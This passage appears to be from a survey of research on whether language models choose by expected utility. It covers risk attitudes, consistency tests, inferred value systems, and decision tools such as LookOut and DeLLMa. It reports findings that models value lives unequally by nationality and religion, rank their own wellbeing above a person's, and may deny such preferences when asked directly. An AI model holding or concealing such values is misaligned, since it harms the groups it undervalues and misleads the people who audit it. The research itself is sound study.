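Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory, a psychological account in which people value money and weigh probabilities unevenly. It includes an exponent on the payoff, where 1 means that every dollar counts equally and a lower number means less appetite for risk. When the odds were stated, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-7B-Think made nearly the same choices, but their fitted exponents were 0.87 and 1.33, which taken alone would suggest that the first model is risk-averse and the second risk-seeking. Three pairs of gambles are too few to estimate these parameters reliably,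 and the researchers advise caution in interpreting them.

Testing the axioms requires choices that share outcomes, as the Allais gambles do. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) evaluates language models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Andrews, Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of these axioms, but far fewer in models that used additional reasoning tokens. This fits the difference between reasoning and conversational models in the gambles, and is stronger evidence about expected utility because the axioms do not assume that a dollar always has the same value.

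Even an old model can look consistent on an easy test. Andrews cites a study by Chen and colleagues (2023), who had GPT-3.5 divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, other people and food. On Afriat's index, where 1 is perfect consistency, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 and did better than people in comparable experiments. But each task involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, so its choices had few chances to conflict.

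### What a single token reveals

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster studied how language models choose when they have no room to reason. They gave twelve models pairs of portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary). The prompt ended with "I choose Option", and the model's next token was its choice.

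To pick a token, a language model first gives each one in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software then makes the probability of each token proportional to exp(u/τ), where u is the logit and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Dividing one probability by the other gives

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B) / τ)

At a temperature of 1, equal logits give even odds, and a lead of 1 for A gives odds of about 2.7 to 1.

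Economists already had a model of this form, the logit model that Daniel McFadden published in 1972. In it, a chooser adds random noise to the utility of each option and takes the option with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the resulting probabilities match the formula exactly. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but a researcher with an open model can read its logits directly.

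The match is not evidence that the model has preferences, however, because it holds for any next token. When a model completes "The capital of France is", its logits also fit McFadden's formula, but nobody would call them utilities. The logits in the portfolio task can be called utilities only if they depend on return and risk in a stable way.

To find out, Buchanan and Foster assumed a quadratic utility function, in which a return of x percent is worth x − βx². If μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, the average of x² is μ² + σ², so the expected utility of a portfolio is

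μ − β(μ² + σ²)

When β is zero, only the expected return matters, and a higher β means stronger risk aversion. The estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114, about 3.7 times as high, for Ministral 3 (8B).

| | Expected return | Standard deviation | Expected utility, β = 0.0031 | Expected utility, β = 0.0114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio A | 5% | 10% | 4.61 | 3.58 |
| Portfolio B | 12% | 35% | 7.76 | −3.61 |

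The choice changes at a β of about 0.0056, so under the fitted utilities B has the higher expected utility for Qwen and A has the higher for Ministral. All twelve models were risk-averse. A model's developer does not reliably predict how risk-averse it is, since the estimates for Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 were 0.008 and 0.004.

The quadratic formula accounts for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' logits. It can only be an approximation, because with Ministral's β it implies that returns above about 44% become less valuable as they rise. The close fit is weak evidence that the models calculate expected utilities. Each prompt gives the average return and its spread, so a model that penalises portfolios with a large spread could make much the same choices without evaluating individual outcomes.

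### Consistent about money, inconsistent about labels

Buchanan and Foster also scored the models on six tests of consistency. The models did very well on tests involving return and risk, but often did badly on tests involving features that should make no difference.

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Avoids circular preferences | 0.857 | 1.000 |
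| Gives identical portfolios equal chances | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Keeps the odds between two portfolios when a worse third one appears | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The 0.857 is Claude 4.5 Haiku's score in the paper's table, although the text gives 0.957 as the lowest.

A model can score low on the last test without changing which option it favours. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, but if the odds in favour of A rise from 2:1 to 30:1, the model still favours A. McFadden's logit model requires the odds to stay the same, but the basic theory of expected utility concerns only which option is better. Economists call the logit model's requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of independence.

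The high scores also need careful interpretation, because Buchanan and Foster calculated them after removing the effect of the labels. They asked about each pair twice, with the labels swapped, and took half the difference between the two logit gaps. Suppose A's logit leads by 3 when A is the safer portfolio, and by 1 when A is the riskier one. The corrected preference for the safer portfolio is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and the label A adds 2. The model favours safety by the corrected figure, but somebody who asks only once will probably get the answer "A" whichever portfolio has that label.

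Some of the bonuses were large. When both portfolios were identical, Qwen 3 (14B) favoured one label by odds of roughly 2,000 to 1. Overcoming a bonus of that size between different portfolios would take about 12 extra points of expected return. Buchanan and Foster report that the bias matters only between identical or nearly identical portfolios, where picking the wrong label costs little or nothing.

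### Recovering a utility function that researchers installed

An estimate of an ordinary language model's utilities cannot be checked against the true ones, because nobody knows what those are or whether the model has any. Buchanan and Foster therefore trained models towards known utility functions. They took Llama 3.1 (8B), whose estimated β was 0.009, and trained one copy towards a β of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how far apart the two logits should be under the target utility function, and the training reduced the squared difference between this gap and the model's actual gap. They then estimated β again from portfolio pairs not used in training.

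| Target β | Estimated β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The estimates are close, at 13% below the first target and just over 1% above the second. The paper says both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but its own standard errors put both slightly outside.

Training also nearly eliminated the tendency to prefer one label when portfolios were identical, with both copies scoring above 0.98. But the more risk-averse copy's score for keeping its odds the same when a worse option appeared fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

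This experiment shows that the method can recover a model's risk attitude when it has one, and that developers can set that attitude deliberately, at least for this kind of question. The copies don't have to calculate anything like the formula that produced their training targets, just as the umbrella light trained on past days didn't have to contain a utility. If an investor became more cautious, someone would have to train another copy.

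Buchanan and Foster had an easier estimation problem than observers usually do, because they supplied the returns and risks and assumed a utility function with one unknown number. Helzner's simulated agents had unknown beliefs as well as unknown utilities. He tried adding choices with stated probabilities, which in principle make the utilities identifiable, but a realistic number of these choices reduced the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%.

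Helzner also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with his measure of closeness to expected utility. Each model sorted insurance claims and chose between bets on urns, and he varied the temperature to see whether the measure responded. Temperature had a clear effect on the measure in two of the four combinations of model and task, but the data did not support an effect in the other two. He designed the measure for cases like the insurance claims, where he had no answer key and building one would have meant asking experts who might disagree.

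### Does the stated probability drive the diagnosis?

With gambles and portfolios, the prompt supplies the uncertainty. A model that helps with a diagnosis has to judge for itself how likely a disease is, and users may want to know whether the probability it reports is the one behind its advice. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, devised a test that does not require knowing the model's utilities. (The paper's title changed between versions, so other works may cite it under a different one.)

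Researchers describe a patient and ask the model for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they give it the same description and ask it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. Suppose the model reports a probability of 30% for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom turn out to have the disease. Its decisions in this invented example are as follows.

| | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
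|---|---|---|
| Model diagnoses the disease | 20 | 10 |
| Model rules it out | 10 | 60 |

The reported probability of 30% is accurate for the 100 patients as a group, since 30% of them are ill. But the model diagnoses the disease in 67% of the patients who have it and 14% of those who do not. If the model based every decision on a 30% probability, the expected utility of a diagnosis would be the same for every patient, whatever the utilities were. Random variation could make some decisions differ, but it would not make diagnoses more common among the patients who are ill. The model must be responding to something about the patients that the reported 30% does not reflect.

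In general, once the reported probability is fixed, the true condition should not help to predict the action. This rule still holds if the agent consistently distorts probabilities as prospect theory describes. Passing this test does not prove that the reports are beliefs, because a program that reports random probabilities and makes random diagnoses also passes.

Yamin and colleagues ran the test on heart disease, diabetes, and children with fever or persistent crying. They used GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed, though by very different amounts. The researchers used a statistical model to predict the language model's action from the probability it reported. Adding the patient's true condition improved these predictions by between 0% and 23%. When the statistical model also included the patient's details,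 the improvement usually shrank, but it remained statistically significant in 12 of the 16 combinations.

A model could fail because it reports its belief imprecisely. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the reported probability typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If the model acts on a steady belief while its reported number varies around that belief, it will hold different beliefs about patients who receive the same number, and its actions will track the disease more closely than the number does. The reported number would still be an inexact account of the belief, but the model would not be concealing anything.

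Another of their tests checks whether the action responds to the probability in the right direction. Let p be the probability of disease. Suppose that diagnosing a real case is worth 1, a false alarm 0, correctly ruling the disease out 1, and missing a case −4. The expected utilities are then

diagnose: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

rule out: p × (−4) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 5p

Diagnosing the disease is better when p is above 1/6. Different utilities would move this threshold, but the difference in expected utility between any two actions always changes in one direction as p rises. So as the probability a model reports rises, the model should not become less likely to diagnose the disease rather than rule it out.

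Fifteen of the 16 combinations passed this test for diagnosing against ruling out. The exception was Llama 4 Scout on diabetes, where half of the comparisons went significantly the wrong way. For decisions to defer, half of the combinations had at least one significant violation. GPT-5 with high reasoning had none on any task.

A belief about a patient should also not depend on how it will be used. Yamin and colleagues told the models that their reported probabilities would be scored in one of two ways. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, this changed the answers by about as much as repeating the question did, but Llama 4 Scout's answers changed by more than 20 percentage points on average. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning changed all of their answers more.

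Judging by these tests, the probabilities a model reports are a useful but imperfect guide to what it will advise. They usually vary with the action it chooses, especially in GPT-5 with high reasoning, but none of the models acted exactly as if the number it reported was its belief. Because the tests allow almost any utilities, even a model that passed them all might have given far too little weight to the harm of missing a case.

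### What a gamble leaves out

An agent booking a trip has to notice for itself that a short connection might fail, estimate how likely that is, and work out how much its user would mind missing the flight. The gambles supply all of this information, except that some versions leave out the probabilities. Removing the probabilities alone was enough to make the choices of the conversational models, and of most of the smaller open reasoning models, differ greatly from the payoff maximiser's.

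Single-token answers are even less like an agent's work, because an agent usually writes a lot of text before it acts. Buchanan and Foster say they study the preference a model has "before it reasons". Additional reasoning tokens improved compliance with the axioms in Tak and colleagues' tests, so a risk attitude measured on one token may change after a page of reasoning. The measurement is more relevant to software that uses a model for immediate verdicts, such as whether to approve a payment.

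The wording of the prompt may also matter more in practical use than in tests. Ge and colleagues tried three openings, such as "Here are" and "Please consider", and the reasoning and conversational models still differed widely. These changes are small compared with the prompts developers write for agents, which often assign a role. Andrews cites work by Wen (2025) in which roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made a model's spending choices substantially less consistent. He suggests testing a model within one role at a time, which is a fairer test, but the result applies only to that role.

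A model may also answer consistently without acting on its answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices, but the paper reports a gap between such utilities and what the models do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* recommends treating tests of this kind as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

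Another problem is that language models have probably read many textbook gambles. Ge and colleagues made their gambles similar to the classic examples but changed the details so that a model could not repeat a memorised answer. A model could still recognise an exercise in expected value and apply the method it had learned for such exercises. Its choice would then maximise expected payoff, but the model might not use the same method on a task that looked nothing like an exercise.

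A better test would disguise the gamble as ordinary work and vary the odds. For example, an agent could choose between a supplier that will certainly save its user $3,500 and one that may save $5,000. If the agent maximises the expected saving, it should switch to the certain option when the chance of saving $5,000 falls below 70%. If its utility is proportional to the square root of the saving, it should switch at about 84%. Ge and colleagues kept the odds in each pair fixed, so their results do not show where any model would switch.

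## Utility functions inferred from what language models say they prefer

Gambles test how a model handles prizes and odds that someone else supplied. To find out what a model values more generally, some researchers have asked it to pick the event it prefers from each of thousands of pairs. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a large study of this kind, *Utility Engineering*, and concluded that language models have coherent values and that more capable models are more coherent. They make a stronger claim in a diagram in the version presented at NeurIPS, which says that AI outputs "are shaped by utility maximization".

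### From forced choices to utilities

The team wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They gave these in pairs to 23 models, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and told the models to reply with only "A" or "B". They gave each model each selected pair 20 times, ten in each order.

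Since 500 events make 124,750 pairs, the team asked about only 8,965 of them, favouring events that seemed close in value and had come up less often. They then fitted a random utility model to the answers. This treats the utility of an event as a number that varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

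where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. McFadden's logit model works in much the same way, with a different distribution for the noise.

Here is an invented example with three events.

| Event | Average utility | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| You receive $5,000 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| You receive a kayak | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| You receive a coffee mug | −0.4 | 0.16 |

The average utilities of the money and the kayak differ by 0.6, and the square root of their summed variances is also 0.6. Φ(1) is 0.84, so the model should choose the money 84% of the time. By the same calculation, it should choose the money over the mug 98% of the time, even if nobody has asked about that pair. The team could therefore check the fitted utilities against pairs they had held back from the fitting.

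For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted the preferred event in 92.0% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that the team used as a measure of scale, with a correlation of 0.76. Circular preferences became rarer, and Mazeika and colleagues put them below 1% for the largest models. (They give GPT-4o's own rate as a logarithm, which works out at about 2.5% if the base is 10.)

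A random program is a low standard of comparison. The team drew the test pairs at random from a list that included both an asteroid impact and a gift of $10, so many of the choices must have been easy. A program that counted pleasant words and subtracted unpleasant ones would also rank the events consistently, so a utility function would fit its answers almost perfectly.

### Lotteries and free-form answers

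Expected utility requires more than a consistent ranking of events. The utility of a lottery must also equal the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. To test this, the team added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, to the events that the models compared. If $0 has a fitted utility of −1 and $100 has 0.2, this lottery should have a utility of −0.4. If the utility fitted to the model's answers is −0.1, the error is 0.3.

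Models with higher MMLU scores had a smaller average error, with a correlation of −0.87. The team found a similar trend when they described an uncertain event, such as an upcoming election, without giving the odds, so that the model had to judge the likelihoods itself.

These results are more informative than the good fit for events that are certain. Mazeika and colleagues derived utilities from how reliably a model prefers one event to another, and their method does not force these to agree with utilities derived from choices between lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's were. But the average error can shrink without a model passing the test. With even odds, as in the example, a system that ignored the probabilities and gave every lottery a utility halfway between those of its prizes would have no error.

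Another test used 20 scenarios in which one state leads to another. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he does not. If a model values hard work for its results, its utility for "Bob works hard" should be 0.7 times its utility for his promotion plus 0.3 times its utility for no promotion. More capable models came closer to this pattern, though the correlation between capability and error was weaker here, at −0.56. The fit was much worse with unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

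The team's evidence for maximisation comes mainly from open-ended questions. For example, they asked which painting a model would save from a fire at a Boston museum and checked whether it named the one with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time.

They also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 (8B), to give the same answers as a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new pairs rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The model named its highest-valued option on a minority of open questions both before training (36.6%) and after (30.0%), a share the team describes as mostly preserved.

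### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The most disturbing results concern the value of human lives. The team asked models to compare different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. They then calculated how many lives from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Asked directly, the team says, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

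The logarithm makes these ratios sensitive to small differences in utility. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). With a = 0.5, a difference of 1.15 between b₁ and b₂ gives a rate of 10 to 1, and half that difference gives about 3 to 1. The ranking of countries is therefore better established than the exact rates.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Like the earlier models, these valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims well above Christians.

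### Does the order of the options matter?

A model that gives the same letter whichever event is listed first has not expressed a preference between the events. Mazeika and colleagues found that leading models still did this when a choice was close. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". The team averaged over both orders, so such answers counted as a tie.

"Utility Engineering" argues that a model forced to choose between two options expresses indifference by picking the same letter in both orders. For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when the choice was between $3,000 and a car, but it had a clear preference when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices, as expected if the model values the options in these pairs about equally.

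A bias towards one letter, like the one Buchanan and Foster measured, would produce the same pattern. The two explanations could be told apart if GPT-4o also answered "A" at $2,500 and at $5,000. It would then count as indifferent between the car and each sum, although it presumably prefers $5,000 to $2,500.

Wording mattered less in the team's own checks. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini produced similar utilities across seven languages, and when the questions contained typing errors, used different option labels, or followed a long software task. However, *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), a study of moral preferences, found important inconsistencies when it sampled several phrasings of a question instead of one. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues object to forcing a choice between two options because this mixes genuine preferences with other influences on the answer.

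### Several rankings in one model

The random utility model treats inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. Chawla and Thompson (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven language models and four tasks. With a single ranking, noise can sometimes make a language model choose the lower-ranked option, but over many repetitions it should choose the higher-ranked one more often. A language model that usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A therefore can't have a single ranking.

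Chawla and Thompson found inconsistencies that no single ranking could explain, and a mixture of rankings often explained them better. To see how a mixture works, imagine a model that follows one of three rankings at random each time it answers:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

The model will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. A company board that decides by majority vote can produce the same kind of cycle.

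This doesn't necessarily contradict the low rate of circular preferences in *Utility Engineering*. An asteroid impact comes below a kayak on nearly any ranking, so a list of such different events would hide disagreements that appear in harder choices. One of Chawla and Thompson's tasks used moral dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a project about whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. Models that disagreed overall on these dilemmas could still share some rankings in their mixtures.

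Models also give inconsistent answers when asked for amounts of money instead of choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge what a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $40 for a toaster and $60 for a kettle, then someone who has the toaster should pay $20 to exchange it for the kettle. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. The models were judging somebody else's preferences rather than their own, but software agents increasingly rely on such judgements to decide what their users want.

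### Are a language model's answers its actions?

Critics of *Utility Engineering* objected mainly to its claim about maximisation. They thought the paper had shown only that models answer simple questions consistently. A utility maximiser would do that too, but answering consistently falls well short of maximising anything. Mazeika and colleagues describe stated preferences as their primary method, but people often say they prefer one thing and then do another. The critics thought that asking a model which painting it would save was just another way of asking what it prefers. They wanted to see whether the same utilities predict what a model does when it has tools and its actions have consequences.

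One defender replied that the only way to make a language model act is to ask it what to do, so its answers are its actions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophical paper, supports this view with the case of a human whose whole life consists of producing text, since nothing seems to prevent such a person from having beliefs and desires. The defender also doubted that most living creatures would pick their highest-valued option 60% of the time without stopping to think.

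Text can be an action. A model with access to a computer can delete a file by writing a command. But answering a survey is a different kind of action, and utilities inferred from a model's survey answers may not predict which commands it writes, or the reverse. Some utility function fits almost any record of choices, so the useful test is whether utilities fitted to one kind of choice predict choices of another kind.

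Evidence from inside the models better supports the idea that they use something like a utility. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the fitted utilities from a model's activations. The probes did little better than chance on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, but on larger models they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities themselves. As with the chess network, a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. A project at MATS, an AI safety research programme, found an internal representation that both predicts a model's choices and can steer them. The same representation worked when the model played an evil character whose preferences were opposite to the usual assistant's. The steering result is evidence that the representation affects choices between options, but it leaves open whether the representation affects the rest of a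 model's work.

### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model would work harder for something it had said it preferred. They first fitted utilities for each of their seven models in four areas. Three covered lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species, and the fourth covered political policies. They then asked the model to write a competition entry, which was an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. That outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's ranking.

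Three other language models compared each pair of entries without knowing what was at stake, and saw each pair in both orders. The table shows the results across 8,400 pairs, with ties left out. The last column counts combinations of model and task with a clear improvement.

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first | Clear improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
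| Told to make a great effort against not told | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | – |

Only the first row uses the 8,400 pairs; the other rows come from separate comparisons. The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. For the last row, the researchers chose outcomes that developers had probably trained all the models to avoid, such as research on biological weapons aimed at ethnic groups. The researchers removed replies in which some models refused, and the remaining entries were worse than entries written with no outcome at stake.

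Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations for the null result. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, and the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason first made no difference on the essay task. The models were also capable of better work, since an instruction to make an effort easily beat the same prompt that the preferred outcomes failed to improve on.

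A maximiser would not necessarily write better for the outcome it prefers. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and the two outcomes have utilities of 10 and 2, relative to nothing. The effort is then worth 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. A maximiser would work harder for the first outcome than for the second only if the disutility of the effort were between 0.2 and 1. If effort had no disutility, it would do its best in both cases, and it would write badly on purpose if winning led to harm. That matches two of the results. But a maximiser already doing its best could not improve when told to try harder, and these models improved a great deal. If the disutility of effort is instead so large that saving 1,000 lives doesn't justify it, the models may have utilities, but these don't affect the quality of their work.

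Alternatively, the models may have recognised that the competition was invented and ignored the prize. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the work. He added that when models reasoned in writing, they seldom expressed suspicion and more often seemed to take the offer at face value. His first point is not decisive, because a model trained to avoid harm might write worse about a bioweapons sponsor without believing that the sponsor exists. One reader of the study suggested examining the models' activations, which might settle whether they believed the competition was real.

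The study used writing tasks because even its strongest prompt did not improve models' scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. It left out the most capable models because of their cost. The result is good evidence that an outcome a model ranks highly in forced choices need not act as an incentive, and weaker evidence that language models have no goals at all.

### Preferences that do carry over

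Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effect on how well they performed tasks, consistent with the writing competition. The match with donation advice is perhaps unsurprising, since such advice is close to a stated preference.

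*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that how motivated models say they are by a task agrees with which tasks they choose. Ackerman replied that a model that says it likes a task may be predicting how well it will do at it. His own experiment avoided this problem by varying only the prize for the same task.

An older experiment, *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), varied the strength of the incentive. Models played a simple game for points, and the prompt told them that some options came with pain or pleasure. Some models pursued points when the pain was mild but gave up points when it was severe. This is closer to a switch point than anything in the writing competition. However, the prompt described the pain as part of the options, so a model could respond to it just by choosing an option, as in a survey question.

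*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated preferences with behaviour more directly. It fits preferences to models' answers to questions, then uses them to predict the models' choices in games that involve their own payoff, a partner's payoff, inequality and an environmental outcome. The comparison covers only the last round of each game, when there are no later moves to plan for, so poor planning cannot explain a difference. The predictions still differed from the models' choices, most consistently about the model's own payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

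## Building the calculation into a software assistant, and testing that it decides

A developer who wants an assistant to maximise expected utility can write the calculation into the software around a language model, rather than rely on the model to have learned it. In the 1990s, before language models could supply any of the inputs, Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, built a program that used this calculation to decide when to interrupt someone reading email.

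### LookOut

Horvitz's program, LookOut, ran alongside Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened a message that mentioned an event, such as lunch on Tuesday, LookOut could fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) explains how it chose. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. The program also needed a utility between 0 and 1 for each combination of what it did and what the user wanted. These values are invented.

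| | Appointment wanted | Not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in appointment | 1 | 0.3 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, acting is worth p + 0.3(1 − p) and doing nothing is worth 0.4p + 0.9(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.5. For any four utilities, the switch point is

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

where the harm is what an unwanted action loses compared with doing nothing (0.9 − 0.3 here), and the benefit is what a wanted action gains (1 − 0.4).

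The threshold can therefore depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption is worse for somebody absorbed in another task. If its utility falls from 0.3 to 0, the threshold rises to 0.6. Going without help is worse for a user in a hurry. If its utility falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold drops to 0.4.

Asking the user usually does less damage than an unwanted action but is worth less than doing what the user wants without asking. Adding it as an option typically produces two switch points. LookOut does nothing below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the upper one.

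Users could enter their own utilities, and LookOut would calculate new thresholds from them. They could also set the thresholds directly, which made the program like the umbrella light with the 50% instruction. Horvitz says that a threshold chosen this way implies an underlying expected utility model. But it implies very little about that model, because a threshold of 0.5 fits any utilities for which the harm equals the benefit, and the user may not have had any utilities in mind.

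LookOut also had options that the table leaves out. If it couldn't identify the exact day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week. It waited longer before offering help with long messages, because users took longer to read them. Horvitz reports data on this timing, but not whether users fared better with LookOut than with a simpler rule. According to Microsoft's web page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, LookOut was an early exploration, and Horvitz demonstrated it in a 1998 television commercial.

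### What Microsoft left out of the Office Assistant

Microsoft had already sold a product based on Horvitz's research, but without the part that decided when to interrupt. The research project, Lumière, began in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), first presented in 1998, describes a prototype that monitored people using Excel and estimated what help they needed.

The team first had experts watch users' screens from another room and type advice, which the users thought came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, but they were seldom sure. Bad advice was harmful because users took it seriously and started trying the features it mentioned, which convinced the experts that they had guessed right.

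The prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem. It used pauses, searches through menus and similar behaviour to estimate how likely the user was to want help. The estimate came from a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another. If it exceeded a threshold, which the user could adjust with a slider, a small window offered advice. If the user ignored the window, it displayed an apology and closed. So even the prototype normally compared a probability with a threshold, although the team also experimented with setting the threshold by weighing benefits against drawbacks.

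The Office Assistant, the animated helper best remembered as a paperclip, came out with Office 97. Its models covered thousands of goals but were much shallower. They kept no lasting profile of the user, did not estimate the user's skill, and considered only a few recent actions. When the user typed a question, they ignored those actions. Microsoft also left out the feature that offered unprompted help based on how likely the user was to want it or on its expected utility.

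In its place, Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project*, his account of the work, the Office team used "a relatively simple rule-based system" to bring the character forward with tips. His group had worried that this would distract people and hoped that later versions would use the Bayesian method. The Bayesian models ran only when a user asked for help. Microsoft's *More about learning from the past* gives an example of what the product team wanted from them. If somebody chose Print, cancelled, chose Print again and then clicked on the character, it should suggest help with printing.

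The Office Assistant could estimate probabilities but didn't use them to decide when to interrupt. Any annoyance its tips caused is therefore not evidence against choosing by expected utility, but it also doesn't show that Lumière's method would have done better. Horvitz helped design that method, and his account includes no figures for how users would have responded to it.

### DeLLMa

LookOut dealt with one kind of decision, for which Horvitz could list the outcomes himself. A language model can propose outcomes for almost any decision described to it. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to produce the inputs to an expected utility calculation and ordinary code to compute the final sum.

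To help a farmer choose which fruit to grow, for example, the language model first lists factors that could affect revenue, such as the weather or demand, and a few possible values for each. A state of the world is a combination of one value for each factor. The model then rates how likely each value is on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and the code converts these ratings into probabilities.

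Next, the code draws a sample of states and pairs each with every fruit. The language model ranks batches of these pairs according to the farmer's goal, and a statistical method called a Bradley–Terry model turns the rankings into utilities. Finally, the code averages the utilities for each fruit and picks the fruit with the highest average. The language model has no part in this last step, so expected utility determines the recommendation.

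Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on 120 farming decisions, each a choice between two or more of seven fruits. They gave the model a US government report from September 2021, and it had to pick the fruit whose price times yield would be highest the following year. In another 120 decisions, they gave it two years of monthly prices for up to seven stocks, and it had to pick one to buy on 1 December 2023 and sell at the end of the month.

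With GPT-4, the best version of DeLLMa got 73.3% of the farming decisions and 64.2% of the stock decisions right. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 33.3% and 35.0% when asked directly, at a similar cost. DeLLMa also beat simpler ways of prompting GPT-4, including taking the majority answer from several attempts and asking it to consider the unknown factors and their likelihood before choosing.

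The comparison is less impressive than it looks. Guessing at random on every set of two to seven options would be right about 30% of the time, so o1-preview did little better than chance. All the farming decisions also depended on the results of a single year, and all the stock decisions on a single month. A program given only the name of the year's best fruit would choose correctly in the 63 farming decisions that included it. Given the runner-up as well, it would choose correctly in at least 94, or 78%. DeLLMa may have succeeded by getting a couple of rankings right, and testing whether it does so regularly would take data from more years and months.

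The probabilities seem to have contributed little with GPT-4. In a smaller version of the farming test, DeLLMa with GPT-4 got 60.0% right using its own forecasts and 58.3% when it treated every value of a factor as equally likely, a difference of two decisions. The forecasts helped Claude 3 more, raising its score from 32.5% to 40.8%. Much of DeLLMa's advantage with GPT-4 may have come from making the model compare fruits in specific circumstances. The code also treats the factors as independent, although a drought might affect both yields and prices.

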